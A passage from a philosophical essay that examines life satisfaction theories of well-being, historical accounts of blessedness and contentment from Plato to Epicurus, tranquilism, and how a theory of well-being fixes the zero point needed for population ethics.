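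## Replacing enjoyment with satisfaction with one's life

We could ask the surgeon what she thinks of her life instead of asking about her six hours at the operating table. Suppose she says that her life is going very well and that operating is a large part of the reason. On a life satisfaction theory, her well-being depends on this judgment, so we don't need to know whether she felt pleasure while she was stitching, and we might not need a definition of enjoyment.

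Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, quotes Haybron on why life satisfaction theories are appealing. People want their lives to go well by their own standards, and their own judgement seems the best measure of whether they do. That judgement needn't match how they feel. The career woman in Heathwood's example approves of her life while feeling anxious and exhausted, and someone with a pleasant life in a small town may be dissatisfied because he longs for the city.

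### Sumner's authentic happiness

The best-known theory of this kind is Sumner's, which grew out of a distinction between pleasure and enjoyment. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) borrows Eric Cassell's distinction between pain, which is a sensation, and suffering, which is a whole person's response to her condition and what it means to her. After Sumner's first marathon his leg muscles hurt badly, but the pain reminded him of what he had achieved, and he would have felt cheated without it. He was in pain but apparently not suffering. Similarly, Sumner limits "pleasure" to bodily sensations, such as those of a massage or a hot bath, and treats enjoyment as a response to a whole situation that is affected by the person's values and concerns.

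*Welfare, happiness, and ethics* (Sumner, 1996) treats happiness as a favourable response to one's own life. In its fullest form, happiness includes both a judgment and a feeling: a person endorses the conditions of her life, given her own priorities, and experiences them as satisfying or fulfilling. Sumner also holds that nothing can make a life better or worse for someone unless it affects her experience, so a wish that comes true without her knowledge does her no good.

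On this theory, happiness counts as well-being only if it is authentic, which requires it to be informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) illustrates the first condition with a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his firm is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling the company's money. A hedonist has to say that his life went very well for him, but Sumner can deny this because the businessman's endorsement of his life was based on false beliefs about it.

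Nobody is informed about everything, so Sumner needs to say which mistakes matter. *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism* (Berkovski 2012) offers a precise test. We list every belief that the businessman couldn't have given up without concluding that his life was not going well. He is sufficiently informed if and only if everything on the list is true. The list presumably includes his false belief that his wife is faithful, so he isn't sufficiently informed. He may also be wrong about the age of his house, but that mistake doesn't matter because the belief isn't on the list.

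The list depends on what he cares about. Petersen imagines him learning the truth and replying that they cheated him but his life was great anyway. Sumner would then accept that his life was great, because Sumner thinks that how we reassess our lives when we learn more "is surely up to us".

### The judgement and the feeling

The judging part may look circular. If the businessman's well-being consists in judging that his life is going well for him, then he has well-being because he believes that he has it. Someone who sincerely wondered how well her life was going would have nothing to look into. Badhwar reports in *Happiness* that Sumner makes a similar complaint about his opponents, since he thinks it is circular to say that well-being requires a life to be truly valuable for the person living it.

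Sumner can avoid the circle by having people judge their lives against their own priorities. A farmer might care most about keeping the farm in the family, staying married and being useful to his neighbours. He can judge that his life measures up to these priorities without using the idea of well-being or enjoyment, so the judging part of satisfaction passes the independence test.

The feeling part still depends on an account of enjoyment. If experiencing one's life as satisfying means having a pleasant feeling about it, we need to know what makes the feeling pleasant, which reopens every dispute about felt quality. If it is instead a response to a whole situation in the light of one's values, it is what Sumner called enjoyment in 1992, and being happy means enjoying one's life. Berkovski adds that people presumably base the judgement on their enjoyments and sufferings too. This may well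 be true of the surgeon, who is likely to ask herself whether she enjoys her work, but it isn't true of the farmer.

Plant thinks a life satisfaction theorist has to drop the feeling from life satisfaction. He uses Crisp's distinction between what well-being consists in and why those things are good for us. Hedonists agree that feeling satisfied with one's life is good, and their explanation is that it feels good. But a theorist who gives the same explanation has no reason to ignore every other pleasant feeling. Plant compares counting only this one to caring only about how happy people are on Tuesdays. If life satisfaction is special, it must be because of the judgement it involves.

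*Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2020) describes the best case for relying on the judgement alone. A painter is poor and miserable, and galleries keep rejecting her. She would be happier as an accountant, but she insists that her life would be worse. It seems presumptuous to tell her that she is wrong about what is good for her.

The view is harder to accept in the case of a depressed man who goes through his priorities, finds he has met every one, and feels nothing. He endorses his life, so he passes even the resonance constraint, but most people would say he is doing badly. He might reply that feeling well was one of his priorities, but then he hasn't met them all, and we would need to know what feeling well is. The feeling component of Sumner's theory makes it believable in such cases, but it also brings back the need for a definition of enjoyment.

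### Contentment under oppression

Sumner adds the autonomy condition because some people in terrible circumstances say they are satisfied. His examples include a hopeless beggar, a landless labourer and a dominated housewife. He thinks they have never had the chance to form values of their own, so their satisfaction isn't really theirs. He doesn't claim that their values are mistaken.

This differs from being misinformed. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, imagines citizens of a totalitarian state who are highly satisfied because they can eat boiled grass and have heard that foreigners are even worse off. Reading a foreign newspaper might be enough to change their minds. But the housewife could know every relevant fact about her marriage and still think that a wife should expect nothing better.

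It is hard to exclude her without excluding nearly everyone. Sumner accepts that upbringing shapes all of us. On Berkovski's reading, people are autonomous if they have selected their values through critical self-examination. But a fisherman may have adopted his father's occupation and opinions, never questioned either, and been contented for fifty years. He fails this condition, although nobody has oppressed him. Sumner could require only that nobody denied him the opportunity to reflect. The fisherman would then count as autonomous, but so might a housewife who had the opportunity and had learned not to want it.

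Sumner counts happiness toward well-being only when it is informed and autonomous. Berkovski also points out that this doesn't tell us how well off people are when they fail these conditions. If their well-being is zero, an indoctrinated housewife who is contented would be no worse off if she became miserable under the same indoctrination. If her contentment counts for less than informed, autonomous happiness, Sumner needs to say how much less.

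Petersen finds the same problem with unhappiness. A man points a gun at you and says he will shoot when he has counted to ten. He counts to ten, then walks away, and you never learn that the gun was a toy. Your terror rested on a false belief, so by Sumner's conditions it wasn't bad for you, which is very hard to believe. The case suggests that false beliefs don't cancel the badness of suffering, so anyone who thinks they cancel the goodness of happiness needs to explain the difference.

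Berkovski also charges that Sumner added both conditions only to get the right answers about particular cases. This seems too harsh. Sumner thinks a person's verdict matters because it expresses her own point of view, and it may not if she is wrong about her circumstances or someone else has implanted her standards. The drawback of this defence is that her own priorities then also decide which facts are relevant. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that the authenticity conditions commit Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism.

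### Lives without a settled verdict

Some people never judge their lives as a whole. Feldman describes a happy-go-lucky man who doesn't reflect on his life and would be dissatisfied if he did. Raibley asks whether someone who never makes such a judgment is doing badly, has a well-being of zero, or has no level of well-being at all. None of these answers seems right for someone who is cheerfully repairing a bicycle.

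A theorist can appeal to the verdict the man would give if he thought about it. Feldman calls this kind of theory hypothetical, as opposed to actual. But such a theory implies that the happy-go-lucky man is doing badly now because of a dissatisfaction he doesn't feel and may never feel. It also leaves the person with rather little authority, since he hasn't exercised it.

Haybron has a different worry about people who do reflect. A woman with a good marriage, a dull job and a bad back may not know how to weigh them against each other. Any overall judgement she makes is likely to be substantially arbitrary, even from her own point of view. Plant replies that this isn't a problem, because on a life satisfaction theory people may judge their lives however they want. His reply would answer someone who wanted to correct her method, but it doesn't answer Haybron, because if she could just as easily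 have rated her life five as eight, neither rating is much evidence of her point of view.

Haybron also objects that "satisfied" means a life is good enough. Someone can be satisfied with a life he thinks is going badly, because it could be worse. Plant has a better reply to this objection. A theorist can drop the word "satisfied" and ask people to judge how well their lives are going.

Verdicts can also change for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with well-being. Raibley values eating well and is satisfied with the grocery shops and farmers' markets in his city. After he watches a television programme about Mediterranean cooking, his own meals seem less impressive. His lower verdict is as authentic as the earlier one, because he hasn't learned that any of his beliefs were false and nobody has indoctrinated him. But he doubts that a cooking programme could make much difference to how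 well off he is.

The same difficulty arises over longer periods. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant describes a reformed hedonist who was very satisfied with his life as a hard-partying student but in old age concludes that it was going badly. Either the old man is mistaken about his earlier life, or the student was mistaken about it at the time, in which case people can be wrong about their present well-being. Raibley thinks the only way to keep both verdicts is to say that the student years went well from one point of view and badly from the other, with no further fact about how they went. That would not help a parent who wants to know whether to intervene.

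### Animals and small children

A dog can enjoy a walk, but it presumably can't judge whether its life measures up to its priorities. Plant points out that if well-being consists in such a judgement, a dog has no well-being, so setting it on fire does not make it worse off. He thinks judging one's life requires self-awareness, and suggests recognising oneself in a mirror as a rough test of it. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed this test, but giant pandas and sea lions have failed.

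It doesn't help to ask how the dog would judge its life if it could. Plant replies that a dog with that ability would be a very different creature with a different life. And if hypothetical judgments are enough, Mount Everest might have well-being too, since it would presumably have a view of its existence if it could judge it.

Sumner's theory allows that animals can have well-being. Petersen quotes his view that a creature has well-being if it can experience its life as agreeable or disagreeable, and that the most primitive form of this ability is "the capacity for enjoyment and suffering". For Sumner, the well-being of human adults also requires authentic judgements, because they are capable of making them.

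This is much more plausible, but the theory now relies on enjoyment. Well-being for dogs and babies consists in enjoyment, so we need to know what enjoyment is. Plant also asks why enjoyment would be good for creatures that can't judge their lives but not for those that can. A two-year-old eating ice cream benefits just from enjoying it. By twenty she can judge her life, and it would be odd if ice cream now benefited her only by making her judge her life more favorably. If enjoyment is still good for her in itself, the theory has two components, and we need a way to weigh satisfaction against enjoyment.

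### Are these desire theories in disguise?

Philosophers usually treat life satisfaction theories as an alternative to hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Plant argues that they are really a version of the desire theory that Parfit introduced to deal with his addict. Parfit calls a desire "global" if it is about one's whole life, or about some part of one's life considered as a whole. The addict wants each morning's dose, but he would prefer a life without the addiction. On a global desire theory only the second desire counts, so becoming an addict is bad for him. Plant's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

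1. On a life satisfaction theory, well-being consists in a person's judgement of how her life is going overall.
2. The judgement matters because she is the authority on what makes her life go well.
3. On a global desire theory, well-being consists in getting what one wants for one's life as a whole, and this matters for the same reason.
4. People can judge how their lives are going only by forming a view of how they want them to go and comparing the two.
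5. So the theories agree about what well-being consists in and about why it is good, and they are the same theory.

Plant intentionally leaves the feeling part of Sumner's theory out of the first premise. The second premise fits Sumner's theory well, since he says the person's point of view is authoritative.

The third is more questionable. Raibley wonders which desires count as global. If he wants his life to be such that he eats eggs for breakfast on a particular day, it is unclear whether that desire is about his life or about eggs. Another problem is that people don't always choose their global desires. A woman might want, more than anything, to outdo her sister over the course of her life, but wish she didn't want this. On a global desire theory, outdoing her sister is still good for her. But if she is the authority on her own good, she should be free to disregard that desire.

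The fourth premise seems false. Plant himself describes a gay man who grew up in a deeply religious family and can't shake the belief that his actions are wrong, although he would like to. He may have what he wants for his life, which is to spend all of it with his partner, and still judge by the standards of his childhood that it is going badly. People also judge their lives against their neighbours' lives or their own expectations, which don't always match what they want.

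Even if everyone judged their lives by their desires, their judgements could differ from how well those desires were fulfilled. Haybron says that, crudely, desire theories are about getting what you want and life satisfaction theories are about thinking you are getting it. Plant answers that both kinds of theory come in both forms. Heathwood's desire theory requires only that people believe they are getting what they want, while Sumner's life satisfaction theory requires their information to be correct. This is a good answer to Haybron, but it doesn't show that the theories are identical. Raibley mentions people who are "down on themselves" and judge their lives harshly although they are basically succeeding at what matters to them. Such a person might believe she has each thing she wants from life and still rate her life poorly because she is in a bad mood.

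Plant suggests that anyone who remains unconvinced check whether any of his objections applies to only one of the theories. His objection from whimsicality apparently does. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters in life is having studied some philosophy, which you had done, so your well-being was as high as it could be. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, and your well-being collapses. Requiring information and autonomy doesn't prevent this, because you know you aren't the king and nobody forced you to care about it.

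Plant exempts the kind of desire theory that counts all of a person's desires from the objection, because it depends on the desires people have, not the ones they would like to have. But the global desire theory also depends on the desires people have. Someone who wants to raise a family can't stop wanting to just by deciding that only philosophy matters. If people can change their verdicts at will, the objection applies to life satisfaction theories but not to the global desire theory, so by Plant's own test they are different theories.

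It is doubtful, though, that people can make themselves believe their lives are perfect, even if they can say so. Plant considers requiring the judgement to be sincere, but objects that this would make the gay man's well-being depend on beliefs he wishes he didn't have. That is a serious problem, but it is nearly the opposite of whimsicality, because he can't change his mind.

If a satisfaction theorist specifies that people must judge their lives by whether they are getting what they want from life, her theory is close to a global desire theory on which believing that one's desires are fulfilled is enough for well-being. It then has the same problems distinguishing global desires from local ones.

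### Asking people for a number

Researchers most often measure life satisfaction with a single question. Plant gives the usual wording as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", with answers from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". The British Treasury uses life satisfaction as its main measure when it appraises policies by their effect on well-being.

Two other instruments are common. In the Satisfaction With Life Scale, people rate how strongly they agree with five statements about their lives, and their score is the sum of the ratings. In the ladder question, people imagine a ladder whose top rung is the best possible life for them and whose bottom rung is the worst, and say which rung they are on.

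These measures call for slightly different judgments. The ladder question doesn't mention satisfaction, so someone can put herself on the fifth rung and be perfectly content there. Haybron's worry about lives that are merely good enough therefore applies to the first question but not to the ladder. The five statements also differ from one another. One is about having got the important things one wants, which is close to fulfilling a global desire, and another is about whether one would change anything if one could live one's life over. A refugee who is happy in her new country might agree that she is satisfied but strongly disagree that she would change almost nothing. Someone else could get the same total as she does by giving five lukewarm answers.

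Respondents also have to decide whether the top of the scale means the best life they can imagine or the best they could realistically have. A man who gives himself a ten and then falls in love has no higher number to give, even if he thinks his life has improved.

Plant cites response rates of 96 to 99 per cent as evidence that people can rate their satisfaction by degrees, rather than only judging their lives satisfactory or not. The rates show that people are willing and able to choose a number, but not that they had judged their lives before someone asked. They typically answer in 30 seconds or less, which isn't long to assess a whole life. Plant also argues that the numbers predict behaviour. Kaiser and Oswald found in 2022 that people who say they are more dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to leave them. So the answers aren't random, but a job is easier to judge than a life,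 and people may leave jobs because they feel bad at work rather than because they judge the job unsatisfactory.

The answers are also subject to the contrast effect that the cooking programme illustrates. Raibley thinks he would rate his own circumstances higher after contemplating an impoverished, war-torn country in detail, and lower after contemplating the houses of Newport Beach, California. He says psychologists who understood such biases could change someone's assessment dramatically in a few hours. If the rating is only evidence of well-being, researchers can treat such changes as errors and average them out over many respondents. A life satisfaction theorist can't do this so easily, because on her theory a sincere change in someone's assessment is a change in their well-being.

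Researchers can measure how people feel with the Day Reconstruction Method, in which participants divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. This takes around 40 minutes, which is one reason survey designers prefer the single question about life satisfaction. Studies from 2012 and 2013 found that measures of feeling and life satisfaction give different results. In 2023, Plant was surprised to know of no more recent or substantial work comparing them. He regards the claim that life satisfaction is a good substitute for measuring happiness as tentative.

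Haybron partly defends using life satisfaction as a measure anyway. Theories of well-being broadly agree about which lives are better, so an indicator that is reliable on one theory may be usable on another. This argument is reasonable for comparing people in a famine with people who have enough to eat, but it is less reassuring when a government has to choose between shortening a miserable commute and funding evening degrees that people will be proud of but may not enjoy. Shortening the commute might do more for how people feel each day, and funding the degrees might do more for how satisfied they say they are with their lives. Plant thinks it very possible that the two measures would favour different policies.

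## Defining blessedness and contentment

Someone can rate her life ten out of ten and lose everything she was satisfied with a week later. Several religious and philosophical traditions describe a better condition, which translators usually call blessedness. It is complete, meaning nothing could improve it, and secure, meaning the person can't lose it. A satisfaction theorist needs no separate account of blessedness if it is just a great deal of enjoyment. Otherwise, she has to explain why so many people have thought it better than being happy.

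Definitions of blessedness fall roughly into three kinds, which treat it as the most enjoyment possible, an activity that is complete in itself, or the absence of want.

Defining blessedness as the most enjoyment possible adds little, because this definition passes or fails each of the five tests according to the definition of enjoyment it uses. It also assumes that enjoyment has an upper limit. If people could always enjoy themselves a little more, nobody could be blessed. Security is another problem. Suppose two women have spent the past year in the same bliss, and one of them will lose it tonight without warning. They have enjoyed themselves equally so far, so if only the other woman has been blessed, blessedness isn't just an amount of enjoyment. A defender could reply that blessedness includes all future enjoyment, but then neither woman can tell from how she feels whether she is blessed.

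### Perfection without pleasure

Plato had a more radical reason for separating blessedness from enjoyment. In the *Philebus*, the best life of all is a god's life of permanent, perfect knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this life contains no pleasure, because Plato thinks pleasure comes from restoring a deficiency, and a god has no deficiencies and nothing left to learn. Pleasure belongs in the best human life only because humans keep developing deficiencies.

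The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza reached a similar conclusion. He defined joy as a passage to greater perfection, where a thing's perfection is roughly its power to act. Someone who already has perfection can't be passing to it. Spinoza concluded that if joy is the passage to perfection, blessedness must be the possession of it.

Both arguments depend on the claim that pleasure requires improvement. This is plausible for a pianist who has had a stroke and is delighted to regain the use of one finger. But another pianist may have played at the same level for twenty years and still love playing every evening. On Spinoza's definition, his playing gives him no joy unless it somehow makes him more perfect. Aristotle held that a god, whose activity never changes, has the most pleasant life. If he was right, a perfect being can enjoy being perfect, and neither argument shows that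 blessedness is distinct from enjoyment.

A definition in terms of perfection passes the independence test, since we can describe knowledge and power without mentioning pleasure. But it does badly on the value test, because it is hard to see why a being who knew everything and was indifferent to all of it would be any better off for its knowledge than Henry was for his entomology.

### Loving something for its own sake

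Augustine defined enjoying something as holding to it with love for its own sake, in contrast to using it, which is valuing it for the sake of something else. A man uses his aunt if he visits her because he hopes to inherit her house, and enjoys her if he visits because he loves her. In the twelfth century Peter Lombard collected this definition and two other formulations of Augustine's in his *Sentences*. *Peter of Candia on Demonstrating that God is the Sole Object of Beatific Enjoyment* identifies that passage as the classic source for later debates about the enjoyment of God in heaven.

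Augustine's definition of enjoyment doesn't mention pleasure, but he wrote elsewhere that we enjoy the things that give us pleasure. Duns Scotus compares such passages in *Ordinatio I/D1/Q3* to work out what the word means. He distinguishes four things: wanting a good for the sake of something else, loving it for its own sake, wanting it in neither of these ways, and the delight that follows an act of love. He likens the first two to accepting a conclusion because of a principle and accepting the principle on its own account. But evidence compels the intellect, whereas the will is free to love the same thing in either way.

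Duns Scotus finds that some authorities use "enjoying" for the act of love, some for the delight, and some for both together. He leans towards the act. He argues that when we look forward to an apple from a tree, we look forward to it as something to taste. Tasting is how we get it, and the delight comes afterwards. But he also thinks that once we have distinguished the act from the delight, we shouldn't quarrel about which of them to call "enjoying".

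Medieval theologians disagreed about whether blessedness belongs to the intellect or the will. Strobel, in *Beatific Enjoyment in Medieval Scholastic Debates*, complains that arguments over where to place enjoyment nearly crowded out the vision of God, which they were supposed to be about. Thomas Aquinas placed blessedness in an act of the intellect, seeing God, and held that delight follows from it. He treated enjoyment separately, in *Of Enjoyment Or Fruition, Which Is An Act Of The Will*. Scotus gave the will a more central place. His view fits the resonance constraint more easily, because someone who loves what she has can't be indifferent to it.

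William of Ockham argued that a person can love something without getting pleasure from it. He imagined a scholar who understands something and lovingly accepts it as good in itself, but whose mood is too low to feel the pleasure that would normally follow. Scotus had used a similar example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of the Emotions*, both men also argued that love and pleasure must be different because we love freely but can't choose to be pleased. Peter Auriol replied that love and pleasure are indistinguishable in the vision of God. Adam Wodeham and Walter Chatton agreed with Auriol about that vision, but not about the finite things people love on earth.

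The scholar's book is one of those finite things, so even some of Auriol's allies could accept the example. The scholar enjoys his book in Augustine's sense, because he loves it for its own sake, but he doesn't enjoy it in the ordinary sense. Loving something for its own sake therefore doesn't define enjoyment, though it could still define blessedness.

It passes the independence test because we can tell that the scholar loves his subject without knowing whether it pleases him, which is also why he is a counterexample. It also handles compulsion surprisingly well, since Ravi never freely accepted his phone game as good in itself. Good moods fit less well, because someone in a good mood needn't love anything in particular. Scotus notes that a stronger love can come with less delight. Aristotle thought that the happier and more virtuous a brave man is, the more the prospect of death distresses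 him, because he has more to lose.

The value test is the hardest for this definition to pass. Lucifer, in Scotus's example, can love himself supremely, and nobody in the debate thought that this made him blessed. Augustine answers that some things deserve to be loved for their own sake and others don't. A theologian can say which things do, but a satisfaction theorist who leaves that question to each person can't, so she would have to count Lucifer as blessed if his love was complete and secure.

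### Needing nothing

Epicurus set a standard that many more creatures could meet. *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling* (Knutsson, 2022) quotes his maxim that "the limit of pleasure is reached with the removal of all pain". A thirsty person gets one sort of pleasure from drinking and another from no longer being thirsty. Epicurus held that the second, which scholars call static pleasure, is the greatest there is. Adam Smith similarly asked what anyone could add to the happiness of a person who is healthy, out of debt and has a clear conscience.

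Scholars disagree about whether Epicurus's static pleasure feels like anything, and Knutsson (2019) sets out several of their readings. John Cooper thinks that being awake always feels good or bad to some extent, so a person with nothing wrong feels good. On Jeffrey Purinton's reading, being undisturbed is the best condition for a mind but doesn't feel good. If Cooper is right, Epicurus defined blessedness as a kind of enjoyment, but if Purinton is right, he replaced enjoyment with something else.

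Mere freedom from trouble may seem too negative to count as bliss. Julia Annas suggests Epicurus would answer that we expect something more exciting only because society has given us false beliefs about what we need. Once we lose those beliefs, he would say, we will see that freedom from pain and trouble is what we really wanted. Knutsson is sympathetic to Epicurus but finds this unpersuasive, because plenty of people have thought critically about their needs and still disagree.

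Defining blessedness as the absence of want does well on independence, because we can explain pain and want without mentioning enjoyment, and on exclusion, because nobody with a craving is free of want. It does less well with tennis, since a player enjoying a match still wants to win the next point. It also allows no differences of degree among people who want nothing.

Dreamless sleep is a more serious problem, because a sleeper with no pain, worries or felt wants seems to meet the definition perfectly, as does a stone. Immanuel Kant's self-contentment excludes both because it is the *awareness* of needing nothing. (Kant thought that this only resembles blessedness, since human beings never stop having needs.) But suppose a nurse asks a heavily sedated patient whether she needs anything, and the patient notices that she doesn't and feels flat. She is aware of needing nothing, yet few people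 would call her blessed, or even contented. We could require the awareness to be pleasant, but then we would need a definition of enjoyment to define contentment.

### Tranquilism

*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017), which presents a modern theory of contentment drawing on Buddhism as well as Epicurus, accepts the conclusion about sleep. It holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it. A craving is a consciously felt need for one's present experience to be different. It can start from something attractive, as when a smoker thinks about a cigarette, or from something irritating, like an uncomfortable shoe. Stronger cravings make a moment worse. Moments without cravings are all equally good, whether the person is ecstatic, meditating or absorbed in her work. On this view, pleasure matters only because it effectively drives out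 cravings.

Gloor distinguishes cravings from desires that people form by reflecting on their goals. A student can want a university degree without currently being bothered by not having one. This distinction helps explain how the tennis player can want to win the next point without feeling any need for her experience to be different.

His argument that only the craving matters begins with a man at work who starts longing to be at the beach. A minute later he is enjoying a conversation with a colleague and has forgotten about the beach. He didn't get what he craved, but nothing is wrong any more, so the craving seems to have been bad for him, not the lack of a beach. The example would be more convincing if he weren't enjoying the conversation, since a hedonist can say that he is doing well because a pleasure has replaced his longing.

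In another of Gloor's examples, you are half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. You could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, but you would first have to walk through the cold for a minute, and you would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor thinks staying in bed is perfectly acceptable. Many people would stay, but lying in a warm bed is itself one of the better pleasures, so the example compares a great pleasure with a moderate one, not with the mere absence of craving. People who are half asleep also turn down things they would be glad to have.

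He gets better support from pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but aren't bothered by it. If their pain isn't bad for them, then ordinary pain may well be bad because of the need for it to stop. That supports what tranquilism implies about suffering, but it doesn't show that joy has no value of its own.

Severe depression is a difficult case for the definition of craving. A depressed person may be so apathetic that she has no intention of changing anything, so she seems to be in a terrible state without having cravings. Gloor answers that she must still urgently desire to feel different, because otherwise we wouldn't call her state bad. But the theory was supposed to use cravings to explain why states are bad, and here he infers the craving from the badness. Similarly, he denies that a woman looking forward to a holiday craves it, though she is imagining something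 she doesn't have, partly on the grounds that she already feels good. Heathwood had the same difficulty in telling genuine attraction from compulsion. In both theories, such cases are hard to classify until we know whether the person is enjoying herself.

Gloor's formula covers only moments of experience, but he extends it to unconsciousness, including dreamless sleep. He counts unconsciousness among the best states because nothing is a problem for someone who is unconscious, and this also affects what he says about creating new lives. It implies that, as far as experience goes, a woman under general anaesthetic is doing as well as she could at her own wedding. Gloor softens this by allowing that things other than experiences may matter, such as whether people achieve their goals, and the woman presumably wants to be at her wedding. Even so, most people would think that she is also missing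 an experience worth having.

### Whether some joys are better than calm

Knutsson claims only that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one, and leaves open how good experiences are. This standard is demanding because his list of disturbances has over a hundred entries, including boredom, regret, loneliness, tiredness and feeling like an impostor. Some entries, such as effort, count only when they are unpleasant, so the definition depends on an account of unpleasantness, which may be no easier to give than an account of pleasantness. Korsgaard couldn't find anything that nausea and pinpricks have in common, and feeling like an impostor is even less like either of them.

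Knutsson doesn't count dreamless sleep as undisturbed because it isn't an experience. In a conversation with the meditation teacher Roger Thisdell, Knutsson (2023) says it is unclear where unconsciousness would go on a scale of how things feel. Thisdell reports that every experience he has examined contained at least a slight unpleasant contraction, and that he is completely undisturbed only when meditation brings experience to a stop. If everyone is like Thisdell, no experience reaches Knutsson's ceiling, and people are free of disturbance only when they have no experience.

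The obvious objection is that some joys are better than calm. Tim O'Keefe imagines being warm, full and not thirsty when somebody gives him a chocolate, which he greatly enjoys. He seems to feel better than before, although nothing was wrong.

Knutsson replies that something probably was wrong. When he pays attention to how standing feels, he notices the soles of his feet pressing uncomfortably against the floor, and he says he has never found himself undisturbed. Perhaps O'Keefe was slightly bored, and the chocolate relieved the boredom. Knutsson also points out a trade-off for his critics. If staring at a white wall is enough to be undisturbed, it is easy to find something that feels better, but hard to believe that the person staring has no disturbances. If only expert meditators are ever undisturbed, hardly anyone can make the comparison.

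He also sketches an argument that an experience could feel better only if it lacked something, and that a lack is a kind of dissatisfaction. This seems to confuse lacking something with feeling that something is missing. Someone sitting contentedly in silence lacks music, but she needn't feel that anything is missing. If a neighbour then starts to play the cello beautifully, her afternoon could improve even though she wasn't dissatisfied before.

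Critics have put two other objections to Knutsson in correspondence. The first concerns two experiences that share a single disturbance, such as a mild backache, but only one of which includes the taste of a delicious dessert. The one with the dessert seems to feel better, and it should still feel better without the backache in either. Knutsson answers that the taste may make no difference when there is no boredom or hunger for it to reduce. The second objection is that a disturbance too faint to notice, even when we look for it, is presumably slight, so removing it shouldn't make a large difference, yet the best joys seem far better than a calm afternoon. This isn't conclusive, because Haybron's refrigerator example shows that people can overlook quite unpleasant things, but it would be odd if every calm afternoon contained an unnoticed disturbance that bad.

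Introspection causes a deeper problem for Knutsson. He says that he finds nothing positive in his own experiences, and he lists many reasons why people overlook their disturbances. For example, feelings can be diffuse, we get used to them, and our theories affect what we notice. All of these could also lead someone to overlook a pleasant feeling, especially someone whose theory implies that there aren't any. He also cites Christopher Hill's view that we should trust people more when they affirm an experience than when they deny one. Knutsson uses this to support reports of disturbance, but it also supports most people's reports that some experiences feel positively good, which he denies.

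His point about behaviour is better. We can explain why people seek out chocolate and concerts by supposing that they want to escape boredom and frustration, without supposing that anything feels better than calm. But this explanation is hard to test, because we can suppose a hidden frustration behind almost any pleasure. Berridge's rats are some evidence against it, because they apparently still liked sugar when they no longer craved it. This evidence isn't decisive, since the rats may have been hungry and nobody knows what, if anything, they felt.

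Gloor discusses the greatest joys, such as holding one's newborn child or reuniting with the love of one's life after years apart. He suggests that much of their appeal comes from what they mean in the person's life. If trickery and false memories produced the same feelings, the experiences would lose a substantial part of that appeal, and what remained would be more like the appeal of pizza over potatoes when either would satisfy. He is probably right that meaning accounts for a lot. But a parent who learned that the whole scene had been staged could still think that those few minutes felt far better than an untroubled afternoon on the sofa, whereas tranquilism implies that, as experiences, they were no better.

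## Setting a zero point and adding up lives

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child, and they know that she would have a calm, pleasant life and would not affect anyone else's. A hedonist thinks this life would be good for her, while a tranquilist thinks it would at best be free of problems. Their disagreement about enjoyment therefore leads them to disagree about whether the world would be better with her in it.

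Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Governments face such comparisons when they pay for contraception, or when climate change threatens to reduce the number of people the Earth can support. In *Population axiology*, Greaves describes an outcome by listing everyone who ever lives and how well each life goes for the person living it. According to totalism, one of the two simplest theories she discusses, an outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being.

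### Why a ranking isn't enough

Suppose we know only that Ana's life is better than Ben's and that Ben's is better than Carla's. We can't tell from this ranking whether two lives like Ben's contain more well-being than one like Ana's plus one like Carla's. That depends on whether the gap between Ana and Ben is larger than the gap between Ben and Carla, so we need a scale that measures the sizes of these gaps.

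Celsius is a scale of that kind. Its zero is the point at which water freezes, so adding up the temperatures of several cities doesn't measure how much warmth they contain. Totalists need a zero that isn't arbitrary. If one outcome has two people at level 5 and another has three people at level 3, the totals are 10 and 9, so the smaller population is better. But if we had set the zero two points too high, the correct totals would be 14 and 15, and the larger population would be better. If both outcomes contained the same number of people, moving the zero would change both totals by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

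Totalists generally put the zero at the neutral level, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. This differs from the level at which someone would want to die, since a man whose life has contained more misery than joy may want to go on living for his daughter's sake or to finish building a boat.

We could avoid choosing a zero by ranking outcomes by their average well-being, since moving the zero shifts every average equally. But this ranking implies that it can be better to add a person whose life is bad for her than to add people whose lives are good for them, which Greaves calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose ten people are at level 10. Adding one person at level −1, whose life is bad for her, lowers the average to 9, while adding ten people at level 5, whose lives are good for them, lowers it to 7.5.

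Other philosophers deny that a new person's well-being is any reason to create her. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Most people also think it is bad to create someone whose life would be nothing but suffering. Anyone who accepts both views still needs a neutral level to tell which lives are bad for the people who live them.

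### The zero each definition supplies

Felt-quality theories give the most obvious zero point. On these theories, a life is neutral if its pleasant and unpleasant feelings balance, and dreamless sleep adds nothing. This comparison assumes that we can measure both kinds of feeling in the same unit.

The zero point is less clear on desire theories. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is bad for people if getting what they want is good for them. It might be failing to get what they want, or getting something they are averse to. Suppose Ana would like to be invited to a party but isn't. If unfulfilled desires are bad for people, this is bad for her. If only fulfilled aversions are bad, she has just missed something good, unless she is averse to being left out. Someone with a thousand idle, unfulfilled wishes could be well below zero on the first view and at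 zero on the second.

An activity theory has trouble accounting for well-being below zero, because nobody can be less than not at all absorbed. Treating boredom, the natural candidate, as the bad state doesn't solve the problem, because an hour with a kidney stone is far worse than an hour of boredom and takes up all of the sufferer's attention.

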